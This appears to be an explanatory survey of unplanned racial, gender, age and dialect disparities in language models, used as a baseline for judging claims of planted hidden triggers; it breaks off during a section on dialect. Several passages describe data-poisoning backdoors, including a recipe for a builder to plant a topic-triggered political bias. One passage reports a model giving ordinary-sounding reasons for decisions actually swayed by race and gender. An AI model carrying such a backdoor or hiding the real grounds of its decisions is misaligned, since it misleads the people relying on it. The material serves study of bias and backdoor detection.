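# Unplanned disparities by name, dialect, identity and politics in language models, and what they imply for claims of hidden triggers

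## What a disparity is, and why a claim of a hidden trigger needs a baseline

Companies use language models to sort job applications, write software and answer questions from the public. Researchers have found that a model's output can change when a detail of the request signals who a person is, such as a first name, a feature of dialect, or a stated nationality or party. That detail is a *cue*, and a difference in output between groups of people on the same task is a *disparity*. For most disparities on record, nobody accuses the model's developers of planning them.

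A developer could also create a disparity deliberately, by training a model to serve a disfavoured group badly but hide this behaviour until a certain cue appears. The best-known claim of this sort concerns the code that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes when a request contains politically sensitive words. Judging such a claim requires a *baseline*, which is the range of disparities that occur in models with no known or alleged planted trigger.

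### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model learns how to answer through training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights determine how the finished model behaves, but nobody can work out that behaviour by reading them as one would read a program.

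Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict how a passage continues, using a very large collection of text from across the internet. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning, and by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising those they dislike.

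Pretraining and post-training can each leave a disparity that nobody intended. Text from the internet reflects how people talk about one another. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that language models can absorb and repeat racial and gender stereotypes from training data despite efforts to design the training process to prevent this. Post-training can weaken such a pattern, overcorrect it, or introduce a new one through raters' preferences.

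### Backdoors and triggers

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, the *trigger*, appears. Attackers usually install backdoors by *poisoning*, which means adding doctored examples to the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives an example from image recognition, where an attacker can poison a model so that a small square of white pixels in a picture makes the model assign whatever label the attacker chose.

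Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to build a harmless backdoor of this kind in language models. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, a fixed trigger phrase, and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the pretraining data of models of four sizes, the largest about twenty times the smallest. They then tested each model on 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end. With 250 or more poisoned documents, models of every size continued the clean passages normally and produced gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the backdoor did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training text. It is not known whether so few documents would be enough to plant a subtler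 behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant.

In that experiment, the attacker was assumed to be an outsider who posts text online and hopes that a developer collects it. A claim that a developer sabotaged its own model supposes a stronger attacker. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied such an attacker in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. Theirs is a model builder who wants to sway opinion for ideological reasons, controls all of the training and can poison as much of the data as it likes. They compared triggers made of particular words with triggers based on meaning, where any prompt on a chosen topic sets off the behaviour. To build a topic trigger, the builder collects questions about, say, a politician, adds an instruction to describe that politician negatively, and records a capable model's answers. The builder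 then deletes the instruction and trains its own model on the original questions paired with the hostile answers. The resulting model turns negative whenever the politician comes up, without any code word in the prompt, so from the outside its behaviour looks much like a prejudice picked up from newspapers.

### Why a gap alone proves little

If a model serves one group worse than others, that gap alone does not show whether someone sabotaged the model or it learned the difference from its data.

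An input that reliably changes a model's output was not necessarily planted, because behaviour that resembles a trigger can also arise by accident. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined models that analyse and repair computer code, trained in the standard way on clean data. They searched for short strings that would push a model's output towards a chosen answer when added to many different pieces of code. Such strings, which they call natural backdoors, were widespread across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. One cause was bias in the training data. For example, if a variable name happens to occur more often in faulty code, a model can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of a fault. Natural backdoors had weaker effects than planted ones, but the effects were still large enough to matter. The study concerned verdicts on code, not treatment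 of people, and it searched deliberately for triggers, so it doesn't show how often identity cues would act this way.

How strongly a gap suggests sabotage depends on how often such gaps appear in sabotaged models and in ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 sabotaged models would show a gap of a given size. If 30 out of 100 ordinary models show one too, finding the gap multiplies the odds of sabotage by three, so someone who began at odds of 1 to 100 should move to 3 to 100. If only 1 in 100 ordinary models shows such a gap, the same finding multiplies the odds by ninety and brings them close to even. The two calculations differ only in the baseline, which is the rate of such gaps among ordinary models.

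The baseline is imperfect because nobody can certify that a model is free of triggers. It relies on models that no one has suspected of having triggers, made by many developers with different motives.

### The person judged and the person served

A disparity can affect the person a model *judges* or the person it *serves*. A job applicant is judged when an employer gives their file to a model. The applicant never writes to the model and may not know it was used. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice or code is served. OpenAI calls fairness to the person judged third-person fairness and fairness to the person served first-person fairness, and notes that research had mostly concerned third-person fairness. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other, because a model might rate applicants from two groups alike and still write simpler or less careful answers to users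 from one of them.

A *political lean* is the side of a political scale on which a model's answers fall when the user has said nothing about politics. A model that gives every user the same left-of-centre answer on taxation has a lean but no disparity between users. If it writes worse code for a conservative user than for a progressive one, that is a disparity, whatever its own answers on taxation. A model can have both, and a claim of political sabotage may rest on either, so it matters which one a test measured.

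### The paired audit

Most of the evidence on disparities comes from the *paired audit*, a test that gives a model two inputs identical except for the cue and compares the outputs. Social scientists devised the method to study human employers and landlords. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) describes the audit study as a type of field experiment for cases where people asked about discrimination would give the socially desirable answer. Early versions in England sent matched pairs of actors. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke moved to written applications. According to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*, the name identified the applicant's race or sex, while education, qualifications and experience matched. Employers would have noticed two identically worded letters, so the researchers used different letter styles and regularly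 swapped them between the candidates.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the design famous in the United States in 2004, when they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later used it for roughly 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American firms. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the same design to language models, putting the model in the hiring manager's place. They used real job postings and pairs of profiles that differ only in first and last name, and had each model answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the candidate a phone interview.

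A model is in some ways easier to audit than an employer. An auditor can repeat the test thousands of times and submit each profile in a fresh session, so the two profiles in a pair can be identical except for the trait being tested. But models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce two different answers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, found that this alone made ratings of the same applicant vary by around half a point on a five-point scale. They hoped to detect differences of a tenth of a point, so they needed many repetitions. Gao and colleagues instead switched the randomness off.

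The cue also has to convey the intended identity, and nothing else should explain the difference in results. Gaebler and colleagues started from real applications for teaching jobs and removed anything that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband or the applicant's actual college. They used twenty name pairs for each combination of race and gender so that no single name could determine the result. They also asked the models separately for the applicant's race and gender. When the models answered, their answers closely matched the intended identity.

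### How to state the size of a gap

To define the measures, suppose an auditor sends a model 500 pairs of applications. In each pair, one application has a name typical of group A and the other has a name typical of group B. The model recommends interviews for both applicants in 70 pairs, only the A applicant in 60, only the B applicant in 20, and neither in 350. Group A's recommendation rate is therefore 26 percent (130 of 500), and group B's is 18 percent (90 of 500).

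| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | 26 − 18 | 8 points |
| Relative change, starting from B | 8 ÷ 18 | A gets 44 percent more |
| Relative change, starting from A | 8 ÷ 26 | B gets 31 percent fewer |
| Standardised effect | 0.08 ÷ 0.41 | about 0.19 standard deviations |
| 95 percent confidence interval of the gap | 8 ± 3.4 | 4.6 to 11.4 points |

A newspaper could truthfully report this result as "8 points" or as "over 40 percent". The *percentage-point gap* is one group's rate minus the other's, and it gives the number of people affected, here 8 in every 100 applicants. *Relative change* divides that gap by one of the two rates, so the same gap produces a larger relative change when the rates are low. A rise from 1 percent to 2 percent is only one point, but it doubles the rate. Gao and colleagues report that in the Bertrand and Mullainathan experiment,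 White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks, which came to about 3.2 points because employers called back so few people. A relative figure from one audit can't be compared with a point figure from another until one of them is converted.

The *standardised effect* lets us compare outcomes measured on different scales. It is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual outcomes spread around their average. For a yes-or-no outcome with an overall rate of 22 percent, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.41. If another model scored applicants from 1 to 5 and the groups differed by 0.15 points, with a standard deviation of 0.75, the effect would be 0.2, about as large as in the invented audit. How much an effect of a given size matters to applicants depends on the cut-off score an employer sets. Gaebler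 and colleagues therefore converted their score differences into differences in hiring rates at each possible cut-off.

A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved the result. If auditors repeated the audit many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true gap. Only the 80 pairs with split decisions carry information about the gap, which is why pairing gives a narrower interval than two unrelated groups of 500 would. With 50 pairs in the same proportions, the gap would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from about 3 points in favour of B to 19 in favour of A, so the audit could not have ruled out a gap of zero. The interval accounts only for chance, so an audit with a badly worded prompt or a misleading name can still produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

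### Many cues, some gaps by chance

Audits usually compare several groups, tasks and models, and each comparison can produce a false alarm. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no true difference. An auditor who tests 20 cues that have no effect will therefore find one significant gap on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

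The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for a racial gap, so their corrected threshold was 0.36 percent, and two gaps that passed the ordinary test failed the stricter one. The correction also discards some real but small gaps. A second remedy is to use new prompts to retest the gap that stood out.

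Claims of hidden triggers tend to begin with a search. An auditor who tries 40 sensitive words on 5 tasks makes 200 comparisons and should expect about ten significant gaps by chance at the 5% level, even if none of the words affects the model. The largest of those gaps will also tend to overstate the real difference, because the auditor picked it for its size. Readers need to know how many words the auditor tried, including those that showed no effect.

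### The shape of a disparity

Two gaps of equal size can differ in every other respect, and those other respects make up a disparity's *shape*.

The simplest of these is direction, meaning which group the model treats worse. A saboteur would presumably choose a direction that suits its aims. But a model trained on text from a country with strong hostility towards some group could acquire the same direction without a saboteur, so a direction that fits a motive is weaker evidence of sabotage than it first appears.

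A gap that reverses when the auditor rephrases the request is hard to attribute to design. A gap that holds across tasks and wordings is equally compatible with design and with a deeply learned association. Checking whether other models have the same gap helps more. If competing companies' models share it, common training data is a likelier explanation than coordination. Chen and colleagues found that their natural triggers carried over between models fine-tuned on the same data, and from one model to another trained to imitate it. A gap found in only one model deserves a closer look, though differences in post-training between companies can also produce such gaps.

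Onset is how the effect changes as the cue gets stronger, for instance as a text contains more features of a dialect. The effect of a learned association should usually grow gradually, whereas a backdoor keyed to exact words should switch on abruptly, as the gibberish did in Anthropic's experiment. Das and colleagues tested a design that spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt and does nothing until all of them are present. A topic trigger is harder to recognise by its onset, because prompts can touch on a topic more or less closely and the planted bias may therefore also grow gradually.

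## Names on job applications and patient files

Disparities by name in language models can be compared with those found in field experiments on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a callback rate of about 6.5 percent for applicants with Black-sounding names, about 3.2 percentage points lower than for applicants with white-sounding names. For the later and much larger experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, Gao and colleagues report a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, put the gap in the same experiment at 2.1 points, possibly because they omit that adjustment. They add that the gap varied greatly between employers, so an applicant passed over by one firm because of a name could still be treated fairly by the next.

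### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 entry-level postings from American firms and made four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 in total. Each profile listed a school, a degree, grades and earlier jobs. The model received the profile with the firm's name, job title, location and posting date. The researchers tested fourteen models from eight developers on all the pairs. They also compared male with female names in thirteen of those models, using 48,048 pairs.

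In the table below, a positive gap favours White or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names. The share of "yes" answers comes from the race audit.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Race gap in points (95 percent interval) | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 |
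| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
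| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the only model whose racial gap is in the same direction as human employers'. Of the other thirteen, nine favour Black names and four have intervals that include zero. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model that clearly favours men, while ten of the other twelve favour women. The largest gap in the audit, by race or gender, is in Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced women 5.80 percentage points more often than men. Because it advanced only a quarter of applicants, women were about 26 percent more likely than men to advance.

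### The GPT-3.5 result by hand

The first row of the table needs only two counts. GPT-3.5-turbo made split decisions in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them it advanced only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 points.

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data, shows whether luck could produce such a split. If the race that a name suggests made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The 1,396 split pairs should then divide into roughly 698 and 698. Writing b and c for the two actual counts, the test statistic is

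χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

Subtracting 1 makes a small correction for counts being whole numbers. This statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5 percent of the time, so chance is not a realistic explanation for a value of 185.6. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not quite true because four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times to calculate the intervals in the table.

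By contrast, the same calculation shows no clear preference for either group in GPT-oss-120b. Of its split pairs, 1,382 favour White names and 1,421 favour Black names, and the statistic is about 0.5, which is what a fair coin would produce. Yet the model has twice as many split pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo. The verdict differed between the two names in nearly 12 percent of pairs. Some of these splits may be leftover randomness, which the lowest randomness setting does not always remove. The rest would mean that an applicant can lose an interview because of a name even when the two groups are treated equally overall.

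The comparison with human employers also depends on how often each accepts applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of applicants, so the 2.12-point gap made little relative difference to their chance of advancing, but it meant that the model rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often. Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers rejected nearly everyone, so the relative difference was large in callbacks and small in rejections.

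GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13 percent of applicants in the race audit and 45 percent in the gender audit, although the instructions and postings were the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is about 200 times the model's racial gap and suggests caution in interpreting the smallest gaps.

### One model from 2023

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap goes from +2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini. They suspect changes in post-training, one of several explanations discussed later. But they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the claim that an earlier generation favoured White names is based on that model alone.

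Another of their claims has the same weakness. They report that racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, and take this as a sign of a common cause in post-training. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both figures. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it falls to roughly zero, because Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap but almost no racial gap, and Llama-3.1-8B has nearly the reverse pattern.

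The best-known evidence that some models favour White names comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They studied embedding models, which turn texts into long lists of numbers rather than answering questions. Texts with related content get similar lists, so an employer can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They gave the résumés different first names but always the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each job description, they selected the 10 percent of résumés that matched most closely and checked whether one group's names appeared more often than chance would explain.

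The researchers report that the models favoured White names "in 85.1% of cases", where a case is one statistical test for one model in one occupation. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for race. About 23 of these favoured White names, though the shares reported for the remaining tests, 8.6 and 6.3 percent, do not correspond to whole numbers out of 27. For gender, 14 tests favoured male names, 3 favoured female names, and 10 showed no significant difference. All 27 tests comparing Black men's names with White men's names favoured the White names.

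The share of tests in which one group is favored can be misleading because it does not measure the size of the gap. With enough data, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and Wilson and Caliskan made more than three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Black names were favored in 9 of 14 tests, or 64 percent, by Wilson and Caliskan's method of counting, but the median gap across the same 14 models was half a percentage point. Wilson and Caliskan's 27 tests were also less varied than they might appear, because all three embedding models were built on the same base model, Mistral-7B.

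The direction of their result depended on how they picked the names. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black names, to mirror the American population. When they repeated the experiment with White names as rare as the Black ones, the models favored Black names in 51.9 percent of the tests and White names in 22.2 percent. The population-weighted set is the better guide to what would happen to real applicants, but the equally rare names are a fairer test of whether the models react to race, and with them the preference for White names disappears.

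### Teaching posts in Texas

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 working paper by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about older chat models. They obtained applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They rewrote each application in eight versions, one for a man and one for a woman from each of four racial groups. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral read the whole application, summarised the candidate and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

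The models generally scored women above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates above White ones. Gaebler and colleagues call the differences moderate. None was larger than roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and Mistral's two models showed smaller racial differences than the rest. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the gap comes to about 0.07 standard deviations for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama's gap was larger in points.

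GPT-3.5 was one of the eight models, and here too it scored women and minority candidates higher. Gaebler and colleagues varied the setup to test this pattern, and it held under every change. They had another model translate the instructions into a foreign language and back to vary the wording. They dropped the summary, left out the interview, and added a reminder of federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

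GPT-3.5 favoured White names when it screened short profiles for entry-level jobs at large firms, but minority names when it scored full dossiers for teaching posts. OpenAI may have served different versions of GPT-3.5 in the two cases, but they belong to the same generation. The direction of a racial gap is evidently not fixed for a given model, and the idea that older models just copied human employers seems too simple.

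### When the prompt resembles a real hiring task

Employers usually give a model more than a job title, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the added details affect disparities by name in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had models screen information technology résumés under different names, with one of four warnings against bias in every prompt. With little context, the warnings kept gaps in interview rates below about 2 percentage points in the four openly available models. They then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose to between 6 and 9 points. The largest reported gaps were about 12 points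 when averaged over the four warnings, and 15 points for single combinations of model, context and warning.

The details were hard to predict. When the researchers asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, the gap under Meta's description vanished. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, it came back. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) The gap stayed about the same size when they deleted all praise of diversity from Meta's description, which they had tested as a plausible cause. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps as well. Only the direction was constant, with every gap favouring Black over White and female over male candidates.

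Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed. The model never acknowledged this in its reasoning and gave ordinary grounds for each decision.

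The researchers also replaced the name as a cue. They added one line to an anonymous résumé, saying that the applicant was active in the alumni network of a certain college. Some applicants got Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Models favoured the first group. A college signals prestige and region as well as race, so Karvonen and Marks looked inside the openly available models for a more specific cause. While a model processes text, each of its layers holds a list of numbers, v. From a separate set of invented scenarios they computed the direction u along which these numbers differ on average between Black and White people, and the midpoint b between the two groups on that direction. They then moved every list to the midpoint:

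v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and the edit changes only that component of v. The researchers did the same for gender. These edits reduced the gaps between names to below 2.5 points, usually below 1, and also shrank the gap between colleges. Because the researchers built u without using any colleges, the models were probably treating the college at least partly as a sign of race.

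Seven or so ordinary models from four companies treated two groups alike until a company's name appeared in the prompt, then opened a gap of ten points, all in the same direction, and gave innocent reasons for it. This matters for claims of sabotage because a model with a hidden trigger would be expected to behave in much the same way.

### Choosing between two applicants

In the audit by Bone and colleagues, a model instead had to choose which of two different applicants to interview for a vacancy. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and repeated each version twenty times, half of them with the order reversed. With 76 occupations, ten vacancies in each and eight versions of the applicant, every model made 121,600 decisions. The researchers tested ten openly available models from ten developers, both as base models and after post-training.

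After post-training, the models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. The largest gender gap was in Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, which picked women 9.8 points more often than men, up from 3.3 points in its base version. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4 picked Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than White ones, but afterwards the gaps were close to zero. These are among the few large gaps against Black applicants in recent models, and people who use only the post-trained versions would not see them.

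Age produced the widest gaps. All ten finished models picked applicants over 45 less often than those under 35, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Post-training had widened the gap in eight of them, most of all in Granite 4, which went from no gap to 10 points. The ten developers compete with one another and work in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates, so a common plan is very unlikely to explain the gaps.

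Forcing a model to choose between two applicants probably enlarges such gaps, because when the two are about equally qualified, a small effect from a name or a date can determine the choice. Race, gender and age together accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation in the finished models' decisions, compared with 16.5 percent for the match between the applicant's background and the job.

Because the models resemble each other, an applicant can face the same disparity from many of them. Bone and colleagues measured the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would reject more often than not. It rose from 5.6 percent with base models to 17.3 percent with finished ones, mainly because the finished models agreed more about qualifications. But with the finished models, the share was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. Human employers in the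 Kline experiment differed so much that a rejected applicant could hope for better treatment elsewhere, but that hope shrinks if most firms rely on similar models.

### Patient files

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite evidence that American doctors treat pain less in minority patients than in White patients. They also cite an emergency-department study in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid for similar pain. To find out whether language models show the same disparities, they tested 17 models in November 2026, including models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Some models ran in more than one setting, such as with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for a total of 24 configurations.

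Each model played a physician who read a short case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on medication. Six cases came from Young and Matthews and fifty from Q-Pain, an older set by a clinical expert. Every case appeared with eight patient identities, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. The file either stated race and sex or gave only a name, though pronouns in the Q-Pain cases still revealed the patient's sex. The researchers compared each patient with a White man in the same case.

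In a pilot, the file included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61 to 100 percent of answers. Those answers could not reveal bias in how the models assess pain, so the researchers replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

The main result is that none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms across the whole study, though 25 passed the ordinary 5 percent threshold. For pain ratings, the Q-Pain cases also provide evidence that differences were small, since 237 of 238 were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions are less certain. The first part of the study used only four models and six cases, and could have missed gaps of up to 20 percentage points. On the fifty Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out gaps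 above 10 points for most comparisons but not all.

Six differences survived a milder correction within single configurations, and all six favoured Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than White men's and, with reasoning on, offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often. The only other models with such a difference, gpt-oss 120B and Reflection AI's new model Beam, rated Black women's pain slightly higher. All six differences appeared when the file stated the patient's race outright. The pattern was weaker with names, which would fit models that react more to the word "Black" than to anything a name conveys.

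Young and Matthews also measured a *noise floor*, the rate at which a model changes its answer when someone repeats the identical prompt. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer only slightly more often, by a median of half a percentage point. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 percent of answers and another in 93 percent. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when it ran at full precision on a commercial service than when a compressed copy ran on the researchers' own computer. An audit of one installation is therefore weak evidence about another. A preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, which Young and Matthews summarise, likewise found no gap that survived correction.

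### What a name signals besides race

Every audit with names assumes that "Greg" and "Jamal" differ by race, though names also suggest age, region and social class, and differ in how often they appear in the model's training data. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé summaries with 320 first names, therefore treats its racial labels as shorthand for what the names convey, not as facts about people.

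Familiarity is the best documented of these side effects, because the direction of Wilson and Caliskan's result depended on it. Class is harder to separate from race, because American parents of different incomes and levels of education choose different names, both within and between racial groups. If a model marks down "Latisha" relative to "Kristine", the reason could be race, an assumption about the family's income, or both. The reason makes no difference to the applicant, but it matters to anyone looking for a cause, since a developer who planted a trigger for race would have had no reason to tie it to income.

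Young and Matthews give an example of how using too few names can mislead an audit. Their first set of cases had only two White male names, and Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one name. Patients in the other groups scored an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have reported a bias in favour of minority patients. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they present it as a warning rather than a finding.

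Bone and colleagues used 500 names for each combination of race and gender, which makes an accident of this kind unlikely. But using more names doesn't remove the effect of class if most of the names in one list suggest a poorer background. It also doesn't solve the problem of reusing names from earlier studies. Gao and colleagues and Young and Matthews both took names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list, which many articles on discrimination have printed since 2004. A model may have learned to associate those names with tests for racial bias, and may respond to them more carefully than to the names of ordinary applicants.

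Models can still infer a person's background when the name is removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes an experiment with 620 résumés and nine openly available models, in which every version of a résumé listed the same languages. The models recovered the applicant's background from the remaining text at a rate of 0.757. Gaebler and colleagues likewise found that models could accurately infer race and gender from application files without names or pronouns. A name audit therefore tests only one of the ways a person's identity can influence a decision, and a model that passes it may still react to the others.

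### The range of sizes and directions

The table gives the extremes each audit found. Wilson and Caliskan are missing because their headline figures are counts of tests, not sizes of gaps.

| Audit | Decision | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human employers | Callback | 1.6 to 3.2 points for White names | not covered here |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no, short profile | 2.12 points for White to 3.01 for Black names | 1.92 points for men to 5.80 for women |
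| Gaebler and colleagues | Score from 1 to 5, full dossier | Up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, mostly for minority candidates | Up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations for women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no, with company details | Up to about 12 points for Black candidates | Same direction, usually smaller |
| Bone and colleagues | Choice between two applicants | 7.1 points for White applicants in one base model, near zero after post-training | Up to 9.8 points for women |
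| Young and Matthews | Pain rating and opioids | Mostly none; at most 0.17 points of pain and 10 percentage points of opioid offers, for Black patients | No consistent direction |

On short, plain screening tasks, racial gaps of up to about 3 points are ordinary, and many models show none. When the prompt includes realistic company details, gaps of 6 to 12 points occur in models that no one suspects of sabotage. In finished chat models, the gaps mostly favour Black and female candidates, so a 10-point gap against Black applicants on a hiring task would stand out more than a gap of the same size in their favour.

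Outside résumé screening, it is less clear which groups models favour. Young and Matthews cite an audit of the advice models give about named people, which used 42 kinds of prompt. Names associated with minorities and women got worse advice, and Black women's names got the worst. They also cite an audit of hiring emails in which White applicants were favoured over Hispanic applicants, though the results changed with the prompt.

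## Dialect: judgements of people who write in African American English

A person's dialect can signal their race even when the text contains no name. *African American English* (AAE), which some papers call AAVE, is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and it has its own grammatical rules. An unchanging "be" marks a habit, so "she be drinking" means she usually drinks. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she parking", and can put two negatives in one clause, as in "ain't nobody". Researchers compare AAE with Standard American English ("standard English" for short).

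When names signaled race, most finished chat models gave Black applicants a small advantage or none. But nearly all models released between 2019 and 2025 have judged people who write in African American English (AAE) more harshly than people who write the same thing in standard English, and nobody accuses the developers of planning this.

### How matched guise probing works

Linguists study attitudes to dialect with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique to language models, as *matched guise probing*, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. *Nature* later published the study as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

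The researchers compared 2,019 tweets in AAE with their standard English translations. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into an unfinished sentence about its writer, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be". The prompts never mention race. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigns to each of 37 trait words as the next word. They repeated this with nine such sentences, because small changes of wording can shift a model's predictions.

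For each trait, they divided the probability after the AAE text by the probability after the standard text, took the logarithm, and averaged over all n pairs:

q(trait) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(trait | AAE text) ÷ p(trait | standard text) ]

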